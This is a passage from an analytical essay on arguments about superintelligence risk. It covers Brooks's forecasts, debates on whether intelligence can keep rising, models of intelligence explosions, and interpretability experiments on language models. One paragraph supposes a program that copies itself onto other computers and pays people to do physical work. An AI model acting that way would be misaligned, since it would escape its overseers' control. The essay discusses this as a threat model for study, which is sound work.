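The best iPhone of 2017 held 256 gigabytes. Growth in storage had stopped because 160 gigabytes was enough for any reasonable person's music and videos. Brooks says exponential growth can end when nobody has a reason to pay for more, or when it reaches a physical limit. He thought the success of deep learning was an isolated event, thirty years in the making, and that no law determined when the next would come.

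The iPod example is a good reason to distrust a curve that nobody can explain, but it doesn't help much in predicting when a particular curve will end. Demand for more capable machines may not run out as demand for music storage did. AI performance has kept rising since 2017, and researchers now measure the trend directly. Chalmers's argument also requires only a method that people can keep improving, not a steady exponential.

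The sixth error Brooks describes bears on step 3 of the risk argument, the feedback that might make progress sudden. He thinks hostile superintelligences can't surprise the world, because people will already have lived with less intelligent and less belligerent machines, and before those with merely grumpy and annoying ones. That practice would protect people only if weaker machines caused problems similar to those of stronger ones, and if people acted on what they learned.

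### Bodies, hands and old equipment

Brooks made his name in the 1980s with robots that he modelled partly on insects. Computers were then too slow to keep updating a detailed map of a robot's surroundings, so he let the sensors drive its movements much more directly. Fernholz's New York Times profile, *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, quotes Brooks on his method, which is to find something that everyone in a field implicitly assumes and "negate that thing".

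Since 1991 Brooks has distinguished two properties a machine can have. A machine is situated if it responds to the world around it here and now, without relying on an abstract description, and embodied if it has a body and gets immediate feedback from what the body does. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks 2026) gives an example of each combination. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither. A robot that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning after somebody throws it into the air is embodied but not situated. A robot with an expressive face that talks to people is situated but hardly embodied. A warehouse robot that steers around workers and yields when one of them grabs it is both.

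Brooks thinks that a useful household robot must be both, and that companies now train robots in a way that ignores their bodies. A hand works by feeling how an object pushes back, and at least 18 families of neurons contribute to the human sense of touch. The companies mostly record video and finger movements, and collect little or no data about touch.

Hardware also spreads slowly. In 2017 the US Air Force was still flying B-52 bombers from the early 1960s, and new factories were still using a type of controller dating from 1968. Brooks heard a talk about a self-driving car near Munich in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's robotaxis in 2012. In August 2026 he could hail a Waymo in San Francisco, but it didn't drop him at his house. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory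 demonstration, that even software typically takes twenty more to spread, and that a technology needs over fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. He thinks forecasters go wrong by confusing these time scales with one another and with the much faster pace of hype.

These delays are good evidence against predictions that robots will soon take over most manual work, but weaker evidence against the risk argument. Linux, one of Brooks's examples, spread slowly because businesses were cautious about changing what they used. A program that copied itself onto other computers would not need to wait for customers. It also might not need a robot body, because if it had money it could hire people to do physical work. Waymo already does this through an app, described in the January 2026 scorecard, that pays people around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger has left open.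 Running mines, factories and power stations without human cooperation would still be hard, and Brooks's experience gives some support to that point.

### "Nobody knows" and "centuries"

In his 2014 essay, Brooks cites a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They found no difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts, and a strong tendency to put its arrival 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever the prediction was made. Brooks concludes that no one knows and that people are just guessing. Oddly, he then makes his own prediction that if we are spectacularly lucky, we will have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years.

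Sotala pointed out the mismatch in a comment that MIRI quotes. If nobody can predict when human-level AI will come, we can't justify confidence that it will come soon or that it will take a long time. The study is a reason to distrust anyone who predicts it in twenty years, but it doesn't support the view that it will take centuries.

MIRI agrees with Brooks about the branch and accepts that the knowledge needed to build AGI may lag far behind the computing power. It compares us to an educated person in 1850 who knew of many failed attempts at heavier-than-air flight. That person could reasonably have doubted that anyone would succeed within sixty years, but had no grounds for saying success was centuries away. MIRI allows that we may be more like somebody in 1750.

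The view Brooks criticized was also more confident than Bostrom's. In a 2013 survey of the most cited AI authors, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2070. Bostrom thought these figures put too little weight on later dates.

A distant arrival date for AGI would not settle whether to start safety work now. MIRI argues that learning that AGI was 200 years away would be little comfort if *safe* AGI was 250 years away. Security usually lags capability, because researchers want to find out whether something can be done before they ask how to protect it. Brooks called worrying about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time". He could add that an engineer in 1850 could not have written safety rules for a jet airliner.

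MIRI's counterexample is cryptography, where mathematicians have designed codes to resist quantum computers that don't yet exist. They started early. By late 2024, according to Brooks's own scorecard, the largest number a quantum computer had factored was 35 bits long, while the numbers that protect online commerce have at least 1,024 bits. But mathematicians have known since 1994 which algorithm a large quantum computer would use to break the old codes. Nobody in 2014 had comparable knowledge about AGI, so the case for starting early was stronger than the case for any particular piece of work.

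In his October 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the idea that experts can sense how far off a breakthrough is. He recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium was a remote possibility, about 10 per cent, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. If people about to succeed can feel that success is decades away, the same feeling among AI researchers is poor evidence of how far off artificial general intelligence is.

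Yudkowsky picked cases in which the pessimists were wrong, but many optimists about AI have also been wrong. Both kinds of case suggest that the feeling is unreliable. He also describes a panel of eminent AI researchers who agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them.

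### The predictions of January 2018

Less than three months later, Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, gave much longer and more specific answers. He made predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050, when he will have just turned 95. He predicted that some events would happen by a given year, others no earlier than a given year, and a few not in his lifetime, by which he means before 2050.

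In January 2026 he judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he settled seven more early, leaving 19 open. The table lists the main predictions about AI and robots, with his own assessment of each.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's account in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
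| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Held: language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into repeated patterns | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023; in use in 2025 | Too optimistic: fluent, but without lasting memory |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Demonstration no earlier than 2025; in use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
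| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration no earlier than 2026; on sale no earlier than 2030 | No demonstration |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Very slow progress, except with suction grippers |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
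| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands that humans exist as a six-year-old does | Not in his lifetime | Open |

Brooks's predictions about robots have been his most accurate. Many companies and journalists in 2018 expected much faster progress, and he was right to disagree. But a "no earlier than" prediction comes true if nothing happens, so a forecaster who gave distant dates for everything would do well on predictions of this kind. Predictions that something will happen *by* a certain year are riskier, and his record on them is more mixed. For example, he expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, which has not happened.

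His most striking success was his prediction about the "next big thing". He said that it would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that somebody had already published papers about it. ChatGPT took off in 2023, and the transformer paper had appeared in June 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models, and says he was lucky with the date. The prediction may not be fully correct, since he expected something *beyond* deep learning and language models are very large deep networks. He had also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. Such stories could fulfil the prediction without being true.

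Brooks's prediction about self-driving taxis is harder to score. In 2018 he said that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted area, before 2032. Waymo's service in San Francisco looks like just such a service to an ordinary passenger. Brooks has a category for such cases, in which something seems to have happened but isn't what people promised. He notes that remote staff still help Waymo's cars when they run into trouble. During a power cut on December 20, 2025, the cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation from a human. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked busy intersections.

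This is a good example of performance without competence, since a human driver copes with a power cut by using general knowledge. But the prediction was about a taxi service, and a passenger can now take a taxi with no driver. Counting the prediction as correct makes the test easier for Brooks. He is stricter with himself on his prediction that 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. He now counts services like Waymo's towards the 50, and still expects to be right.

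SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised Brooks most. It had launched 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times by January 2026, which he calculates as growth of 38 per cent a year for eight years. He had made no specific prediction about Falcon 9, so this doesn't count as a miss, but it does show that use of complex hardware can grow exponentially for most of a decade.

The main weakness of Brooks's list for judging superintelligence is that it has no dates for machines that write software, prove theorems or do research, the abilities that steps 2 and 3 of the risk argument depend on. His standards come largely from the skills of animals and children. For example, no robot can carry a package up an unfamiliar staircase to a dark porch, as a nine-year-old can. Brooks has forecast robots well, but machines have improved fastest at desk work.

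### What he expects by 2036

In 2025 Brooks added five predictions for the decade up to January 2036, including one about humanoid robots and one about language models. He expects the hands of deployed humanoid robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous for people to stand near unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. He says that today's humanoids can't get up after a fall or recharge themselves, and that their batteries last for minutes.

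Some enthusiasts expect humanoid robots to fall in price as computing did. Brooks replies that engineers could halve the current in a circuit about 22 times, a factor of about four million, because a circuit needs only enough current to distinguish on from off. A robot has to lift objects, so he doubts that its parts could shrink by more than a factor of four. He does expect robots with wheels, several arms or suction cups to succeed, and he expects companies to keep calling them humanoid.

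Other roboticists share his doubts about hands. In an interview for Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, Ken Goldberg of Berkeley says robots can now do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person, but are not close to human dexterity. At a robotics conference in China, most of an audience of thousands voted against the claim that humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050.

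Brooks argues that language models have learned which word is likely to come next, not facts about the world. When he first used ChatGPT, for help with a compiler, it gave him detailed instructions for calling functions that didn't exist in Apple's software. He predicts that the important work on language models will be to make them show which data led to which output, and to surround them with mechanisms that keep them "boxed in". He accepts that coding assistants have since made "real progress", but calls programming a narrow use. AI systems are themselves software, though, which makes programming an awkward example of narrowness.

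His forecasts have also become less sweeping. In the essay *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (November 2026), he grants that machine learning has had "tremendous success after success". He compares it to steam power, which transformed one industry after another from 1712 until about 1900 and then stopped being the best answer to new problems. He thinks today's methods may reach a similar limit, but says we do not know when, or how far they can go first. This position is much closer to Sotala's conclusion than to Brooks's earlier claim about "the next few hundred years".

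## Is intelligence one quantity that can keep rising?

Steps 2 and 3 of the risk argument assume that machines can keep becoming more intelligent. People who doubt this often run three objections together:

- Abilities such as proving theorems, comforting a child and folding laundry share no common scale, so it is unclear what "more intelligent" means.
- Nothing is higher in kind than human thought, so there is nothing above it for a machine to reach.
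- Each gain in intelligence makes the next one harder, so growth slows down and may stop.

Brooks's warnings about suitcase words and about inferring general competence from one performance support the doubt that intelligence has a common scale. Deutsch holds that nothing is higher in kind than human thought, because he thinks people are universal explainers. Bringsjord thinks there is a higher computational class, but he puts people in it and machines below it. Searle doesn't need any of the objections, since he was willing to grant any growth in computing power and denied only that it would produce a mind. None of the four bases his case on gains getting harder, although Brooks's iPod example suggests that they do.

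The objections don't combine easily. Anyone who says that gains in intelligence shrink must compare their sizes, which requires some sort of scale. Deutsch's claim, even if true, allows for machines that think as people do but far faster.

Chalmers sees no reason to think that humans are as intelligent as a mind can be. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a conversation with Dennett published by Edge, he says that the hundred billion or so human minds so far occupy "just the tiniest corner of this space of possible minds". That suggests that very different minds are possible, but not that they would be better. His 2010 paper has a stronger argument, that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to an upper limit on intelligence.

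### An explosion without a single scale

Chalmers admits that his argument, as he first states it, needs a measure that gives every system an intelligence score, and he points out that much depends on which measure is used. Suppose that four generations of machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800, so that each scores twice as much as the last. The logarithms of those scores are about 2.0, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9, so on a logarithmic scale the gains shrink from 15 per cent to 13 and then 12. The same machines therefore show explosive growth on one scale and slowing growth on the other. For this reason, Chalmers accepts only measures that fit ordinary judgements well enough that people would call a system with a very high score far more intelligent.

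The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be centred on humans and will distort what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would still matter enormously.

His fuller answer is that the argument doesn't depend on intelligence. It requires a self-amplifying capacity G, meaning that a system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. People must also be able to create something with more G than they have. Finally, some other capacity H that people care about must rise with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning.

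Suppose that the best human programmers score 100 on G and can build a machine that scores 120. The machine is 1.2 times as good as they are, so the best system it can build is at least 1.2 times as good as the best they can build:

1.2 × 120 = 144

That system can build one that scores at least 172.8, and so on. After 38 such steps beyond the human level, G has risen a thousandfold. H can rise much more slowly than G. If a hundredfold gain in scientific reasoning requires a thousandfold gain in G, the process still reaches it by the 38th step.

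This answers the complaint that there is no single thing called intelligence, but it doesn't settle the factual question of how many other abilities rise with the self-amplifying one, which Chalmers calls substantive and open. Programming ability might increase greatly without bringing any skill at solving social problems or waging war. He thinks intelligence might correlate much more with the ability to calculate than with wisdom.

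He offers two reasons to expect enough of a connection between G and H. First, the connection needs to hold in only one type of system that people could build, not in every possible mind. Second, a machine with a great deal of G doesn't need to have H if it can create systems that do. A superb designer with no sense of touch might still design a robot with deft hands. This second reason is a good reply when H is also a matter of software. But a robot hand needs motors, sensors and many rounds of testing, so design skill alone would produce one less quickly.

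### Legg and Hutter's formula

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to supply the missing scale. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined the intelligence of an agent, which is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, by the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
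- μ is an environment, a set of rules for what the agent observes and what rewards it gets after each action. A game of noughts and crosses is a simple one.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment.

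The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

Legg and Hutter define a single scale for all agents precisely and without mentioning human beings, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks the idea is incoherent. But a single score doesn't mean that abilities rise together. In their formula, an environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one with 5 bits has a weight of 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other gets 0.8/8 = 0.1 from the pair. An agent that earns 0.6 and 0.8 gets 0.6/8 + 0.8/32, which is also 0.1, even though it does well in an environment where the first agent earns nothing.

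No one can use the formula to test a real machine exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that an odd choice of language can give an unintelligent agent a very high score.

The scale also has a ceiling. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. Hutter has described the ideal agent that would get the highest possible score, but it would need unlimited computation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, treats this ideal as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. We can't tell from the formula how far along the continuum people are, or whether an agent at one point can build an agent further along.

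### What the test scores show

Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers use a technique called factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying quantities, or factors, that could explain such a pattern, and they have applied it to language models.

In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed the public test scores of 1,232 models on one leaderboard and 88 on another. He found that a single factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in scores. In 2024, Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. They again found a general factor, as well as a narrower one for knowledge and reading. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, but the gains diminished as size increased.

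In a smaller study, *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded instead that three factors described the results better than one. They called these reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. How many factors researchers find depends partly on which models and tests they include, and all of these studies covered models much weaker than today's.

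The Epoch Capabilities Index puts current models on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so that it can compare models that took different tests. On this scale, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167. It estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Genewein and colleagues call the general method, known as benchmark stitching, a sound basis for extrapolating capabilities.

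Epoch's index would be of little use if abilities had nothing in common, so its success counts against the strongest form of the claim that there is no common scale. But Epoch chose the units and the zero point by convention, so although GPT-6 Astra's score is a third higher than GPT-4's, it isn't necessarily a third more intelligent.

An average can also hide large differences between fields. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that the tasks models could handle by looking at a screen and clicking were dozens of times shorter than those they could handle in software and mathematics. It also found that self-driving cars were improving more slowly. The gap between desk work and physical work is still large. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program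 into another programming language in under two weeks, but Brooks has yet to see a robot that can carry a parcel to a dark porch. Genewein and colleagues leave robotics out of their forecasts.

Scores on written tests are therefore fair evidence of a common factor in written work, but poor evidence about manual skill, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence isn't limited to written work. This gap matters less for the danger, because a machine that excelled at software, planning and persuasion could do a great deal of harm with little or no manual skill.

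The existence of a common factor doesn't show that it can rise without limit. Tall people tend to have long arms, long legs and big feet, so a factor for body size would account for much of the variation in human measurements, but this doesn't imply that people could grow to ten metres. Factor analysis describes how the members of a group differ from one another, so it provides no evidence about what is possible beyond the group's range.

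The pattern may also have a cause outside the models. A company with more money can buy more computing power and more data of every kind, which would raise all of a model's scores together. This would produce a common factor even if the abilities were largely unrelated inside the model. None of these analyses measures how good a model is at building a better model, which is the ability an intelligence explosion requires.

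### When each gain is smaller than the last

Chalmers's proportionality thesis implies that if a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the best machine it can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its maker could design. Chalmers needs this to hold only for a certain class of systems, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

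A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered a parody of the argument for an intelligence explosion. Suppose a superteacher were trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would eventually reduce the gains. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to show that designing AI is different from training teachers.

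The computer scientist Drew McDermott doubted that it is. McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, objected that a series of improvements can go on forever and still approach a limit, if each is exponentially smaller than the one before. Chalmers had himself described a case of this kind, in which the first gain is 10 per cent, the next 5 and the next 2.5. If these are percentages of the starting level, then

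10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20

and the total never goes above 20, however many generations there are. If each gain is instead a percentage of the level just reached, the gains compound, but the limit is still only about 21 per cent. Every machine in the series is better than its maker, and none is much better than the first.

Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the argument's definition of the series, in which each machine must beat its maker by at least a fixed amount, written δ. If δ is 10 per cent, a machine that improves on its maker by 5 per cent doesn't count, and the series ends with the maker. A series that continues indefinitely must eventually pass any finite level of intelligence.

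Chalmers's reply is logically correct, but stipulating what counts as the next generation of machines doesn't show that there will be one. The shrinking gains McDermott describes no longer count against the argument's reasoning, but they could make its key premise false. Chalmers accepts this, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentaries on his article concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

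McDermott also argued that nobody can extend a method without limit. Chalmers answered that nobody would need to, because more intelligent systems would invent new methods. He added that even if people are close to the best possible way of thinking, greater speed and numbers could still make machines much more capable. He imagined a being that does in one second what hundreds of gifted scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did in five years. Such a being might have no better ideas than theirs, but it would be far more capable than any human.

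### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad takes up the question that McDermott and Chalmers left open. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He denies that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds a mouse's. He thinks the claim that such growth will happen is extraordinary enough to need extraordinary evidence, and that several things make it unlikely.

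One of Thorstad's arguments is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. In the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips improved rapidly from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies put far more people and money into research as its productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. Thorstad says the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't remove it.

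Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt that intelligence can keep rising. If machines eliminate 90 hours of a 100-hour job, it still takes 10 hours. Software might write itself faster, but somebody would still have to mine materials, build chip factories and generate electricity. There are physical limits too. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

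He also argues that adding computing power yields diminishing gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a roughly 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. A survey he cites, by Neil Thompson and colleagues, found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling.

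The games are weaker evidence than they look, because players' strength in chess and Go is usually measured in Elo points, which form a kind of logarithmic scale. A player who is 400 points stronger than an opponent has expected odds of about 10 to 1, and at 800 points the odds are about 100 to 1. Steady gains in points are therefore exponential gains in odds. This is the problem of scale that Chalmers raised, and it also affects Epoch's index. The index has risen at a roughly steady rate, while effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, has grown about tenfold a year on Genewein and colleagues' conservative estimate. That fits Thorstad's pattern only if a point on the index is a good unit of intelligence.

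Thorstad is more convincing about how little evidence Chalmers gives for proportionality. Chalmers argues that a relatively small advantage in ability let Turing design a computer, while an average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so the example doesn't tie design ability to intelligence. Turing's machines also couldn't design anything, so they aren't evidence about whether the process continues.

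He cites population growth as a warning. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that, according to a well-known 1960 model, it would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued.

### Can feedback outrun harder problems?

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to this kind of criticism by separating a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when rapid growth would occur.

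Part of the dispute is whether copies of an AI researcher are as useful as new colleagues. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter argued that if a company employed only copies of one engineer, Ava, they would all have her blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies could retrain and develop different ideas, and that a company that kept hiring people would have to hire less and less able ones. Both points seem right, but neither shows how much research a million copies would produce.

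The mathematics shows why harder problems don't settle the matter. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a standard economic model in which

speed of progress = constant × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent also depends on β, a positive number that measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4. If the number of researchers stays the same, doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. That is less than double, so growth is slower than exponential, as Thorstad would expect.

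Now suppose the researchers are AI systems running on a fixed stock of computers, and A is their efficiency. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many researchers, so L doubles too. The exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, which is 1.3, and the speed of progress rises by a factor of about 2.5. Growth now accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. If β were 0.9, the exponent would be 0.8 and growth would still be slower than exponential. Whether growth accelerates depends on whether λ is larger than β, which has to be measured.

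The measurements are not yet precise enough to show whether progress would accelerate or slow. Kirk-Giannini and the same commenter agreed that one estimate of the returns to software research, for programs that solve a common type of planning problem, had a 90 per cent range of 0.82 to 2.42. In models of this kind, progress accelerates if the figure is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Ord notes that the model describes growth in the amount of AI labour, not in how intelligent each system is. He treats this as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could work on intelligence as well as efficiency. But he finds that growth towards infinity by a particular date is harder to achieve than recent models imply, because the time to produce each new generation would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every generation takes at least a week, growth of that kind is impossible however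 much the machines improve.

Growth can still be faster than exponential while staying finite at every date. In one of Ord's examples, a quantity starts at 10 and reaches about 520 after one unit of time and over 24 million after two. Knowing that the quantity would never become infinite would do little to reassure people living through such a change.

Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained growth towards infinity is a strong assumption. They expect any such curve to flatten eventually, but say nobody knows where. They also calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls by a factor of four each year, work that costs a billion dollars today will cost about $15,000 in eight years. Organizations could then run today's most expensive AI projects by the thousand, even if the best systems had stopped improving. This is a route to Bostrom's collective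 superintelligence that doesn't need the proportionality thesis.

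## Do language models understand anything?

Searle and Brooks both deny that computers understand what they are doing, but they mean different things by "understand". Searle means that nothing in a computer is conscious of what its symbols stand for. Brooks, in 2014, meant that machines lacked certain abilities, such as working out what follows from what they know. Researchers can test whether Brooks's claim still holds, and in the past few years they have begun to look inside language models to find out.

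People judge understanding by at least three standards:

- Conscious grasp of meaning. A woman who hears "the ice is melting" is aware of what the words mean. This is Searle's standard.
- An internal model. Something in her head stands for the ice and its temperature, and she can use it to work out that the pond is unsafe, or that it would have been safe after a colder night. Many cognitive scientists use a standard of this kind.
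- Reliable use. She deals correctly with ice in the kitchen, on the road and in an exam, however the question comes up.

A system can meet one standard of understanding and fail another. A vast table of stored answers could be reliable without containing a model of anything. A student can have a good mental model of an electrical circuit and still get half the questions on an exam wrong.

### Brooks's complaints as questions

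Brooks's 2014 list of what deep learning could not do turns into four questions that researchers can test:

1. Does the system treat cats as more like dogs than like salamanders?
2. Can it work out what its knowledge implies, and tell when the knowledge applies?
3. Can it work out what would follow if something were different?
4. Can it say how it knows?

Any current chatbot can answer the question about cats, which is more than older methods achieved. In the same Robohub essay, Brooks described Cyc, a project that had spent twenty years writing down common sense as millions of logical sentences without producing a system with even a simple understanding of the world. But many web pages say that cats and dogs are mammals, so a chatbot could repeat the right answer without any model of animals. Researchers therefore examine what happens inside a network, or give it tasks whose answers it can't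 have copied.

### A game board inside a network

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of their opponent's discs that they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue game transcripts with legal moves. The transcripts list only the squares played, so the network was given neither the board nor the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that its moves are nonetheless legal over 99 per cent of the time.

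The network might have done this by picking up patterns in the lists or by keeping track of the board. To find out which, Li's team trained a separate small network, called a probe, for each of the 64 squares. Each probe used Othello-GPT's internal activity to classify its square as black, white or blank. The probes did well, but that alone is only weak evidence that Othello-GPT kept track of the board, because the probes might have computed the board themselves from traces of the moves.

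The team therefore changed Othello-GPT's internal activity until the probes showed a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on that board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the internal board helps to cause the predictions. Some of the altered boards could not arise in any legal game, so the network was not repeating something from its training. It had worked out what would follow if the board were different, though only within the narrow domain of Othello.

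Li's team had reported poor results from linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the network's activity. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then found a simpler code for the board in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They showed that linear probes succeed when trained to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or blank. This is a natural way for the network to record the discs because it plays both sides in turn. The result also weakens the worry about probes, since a linear probe is too simple to work out much of the board by itself. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported that linear probes succeeded even on a version of Othello-GPT with a single layer.

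*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also criticizes probing. It retests the hypothesis with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports evidence it describes as more direct that such models can learn the Othello board.

These experiments are evidence that a system trained to predict the next item in a sequence can learn more than which items tend to follow which. Othello-GPT meets the internal-model standard to a considerable degree, but only for a game with 64 squares and exact rules. The experiments don't show whether a chatbot has anything similar for animals or people.

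### Unspoken steps in Claude

In the 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, looked for intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the article *J-Space* (2026), the paper traced hidden multi-step reasoning and the planning of rhymes. For example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found internal activity that stood for Texas before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that activity with the equivalent for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

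In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested this kind of reasoning on a larger scale in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a method called the Jacobian lens to look for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to produce a particular word. For each word, they calculated how much a small change in a layer's activity raises the chance that the model will produce that word then or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. The lens shows which words are active inside the model while it is writing something else.

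In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, similar swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

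Swapping the intermediate concept ("spider") took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer ("8"), which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. This counts against the possible objection that the pattern for "spider" simply has some of the pattern for "8" mixed into it.

The lens showed similar traces of planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model finished the couplet with "the coming fight", and "fight" already appeared in the lens at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "the morning light" instead, changing the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

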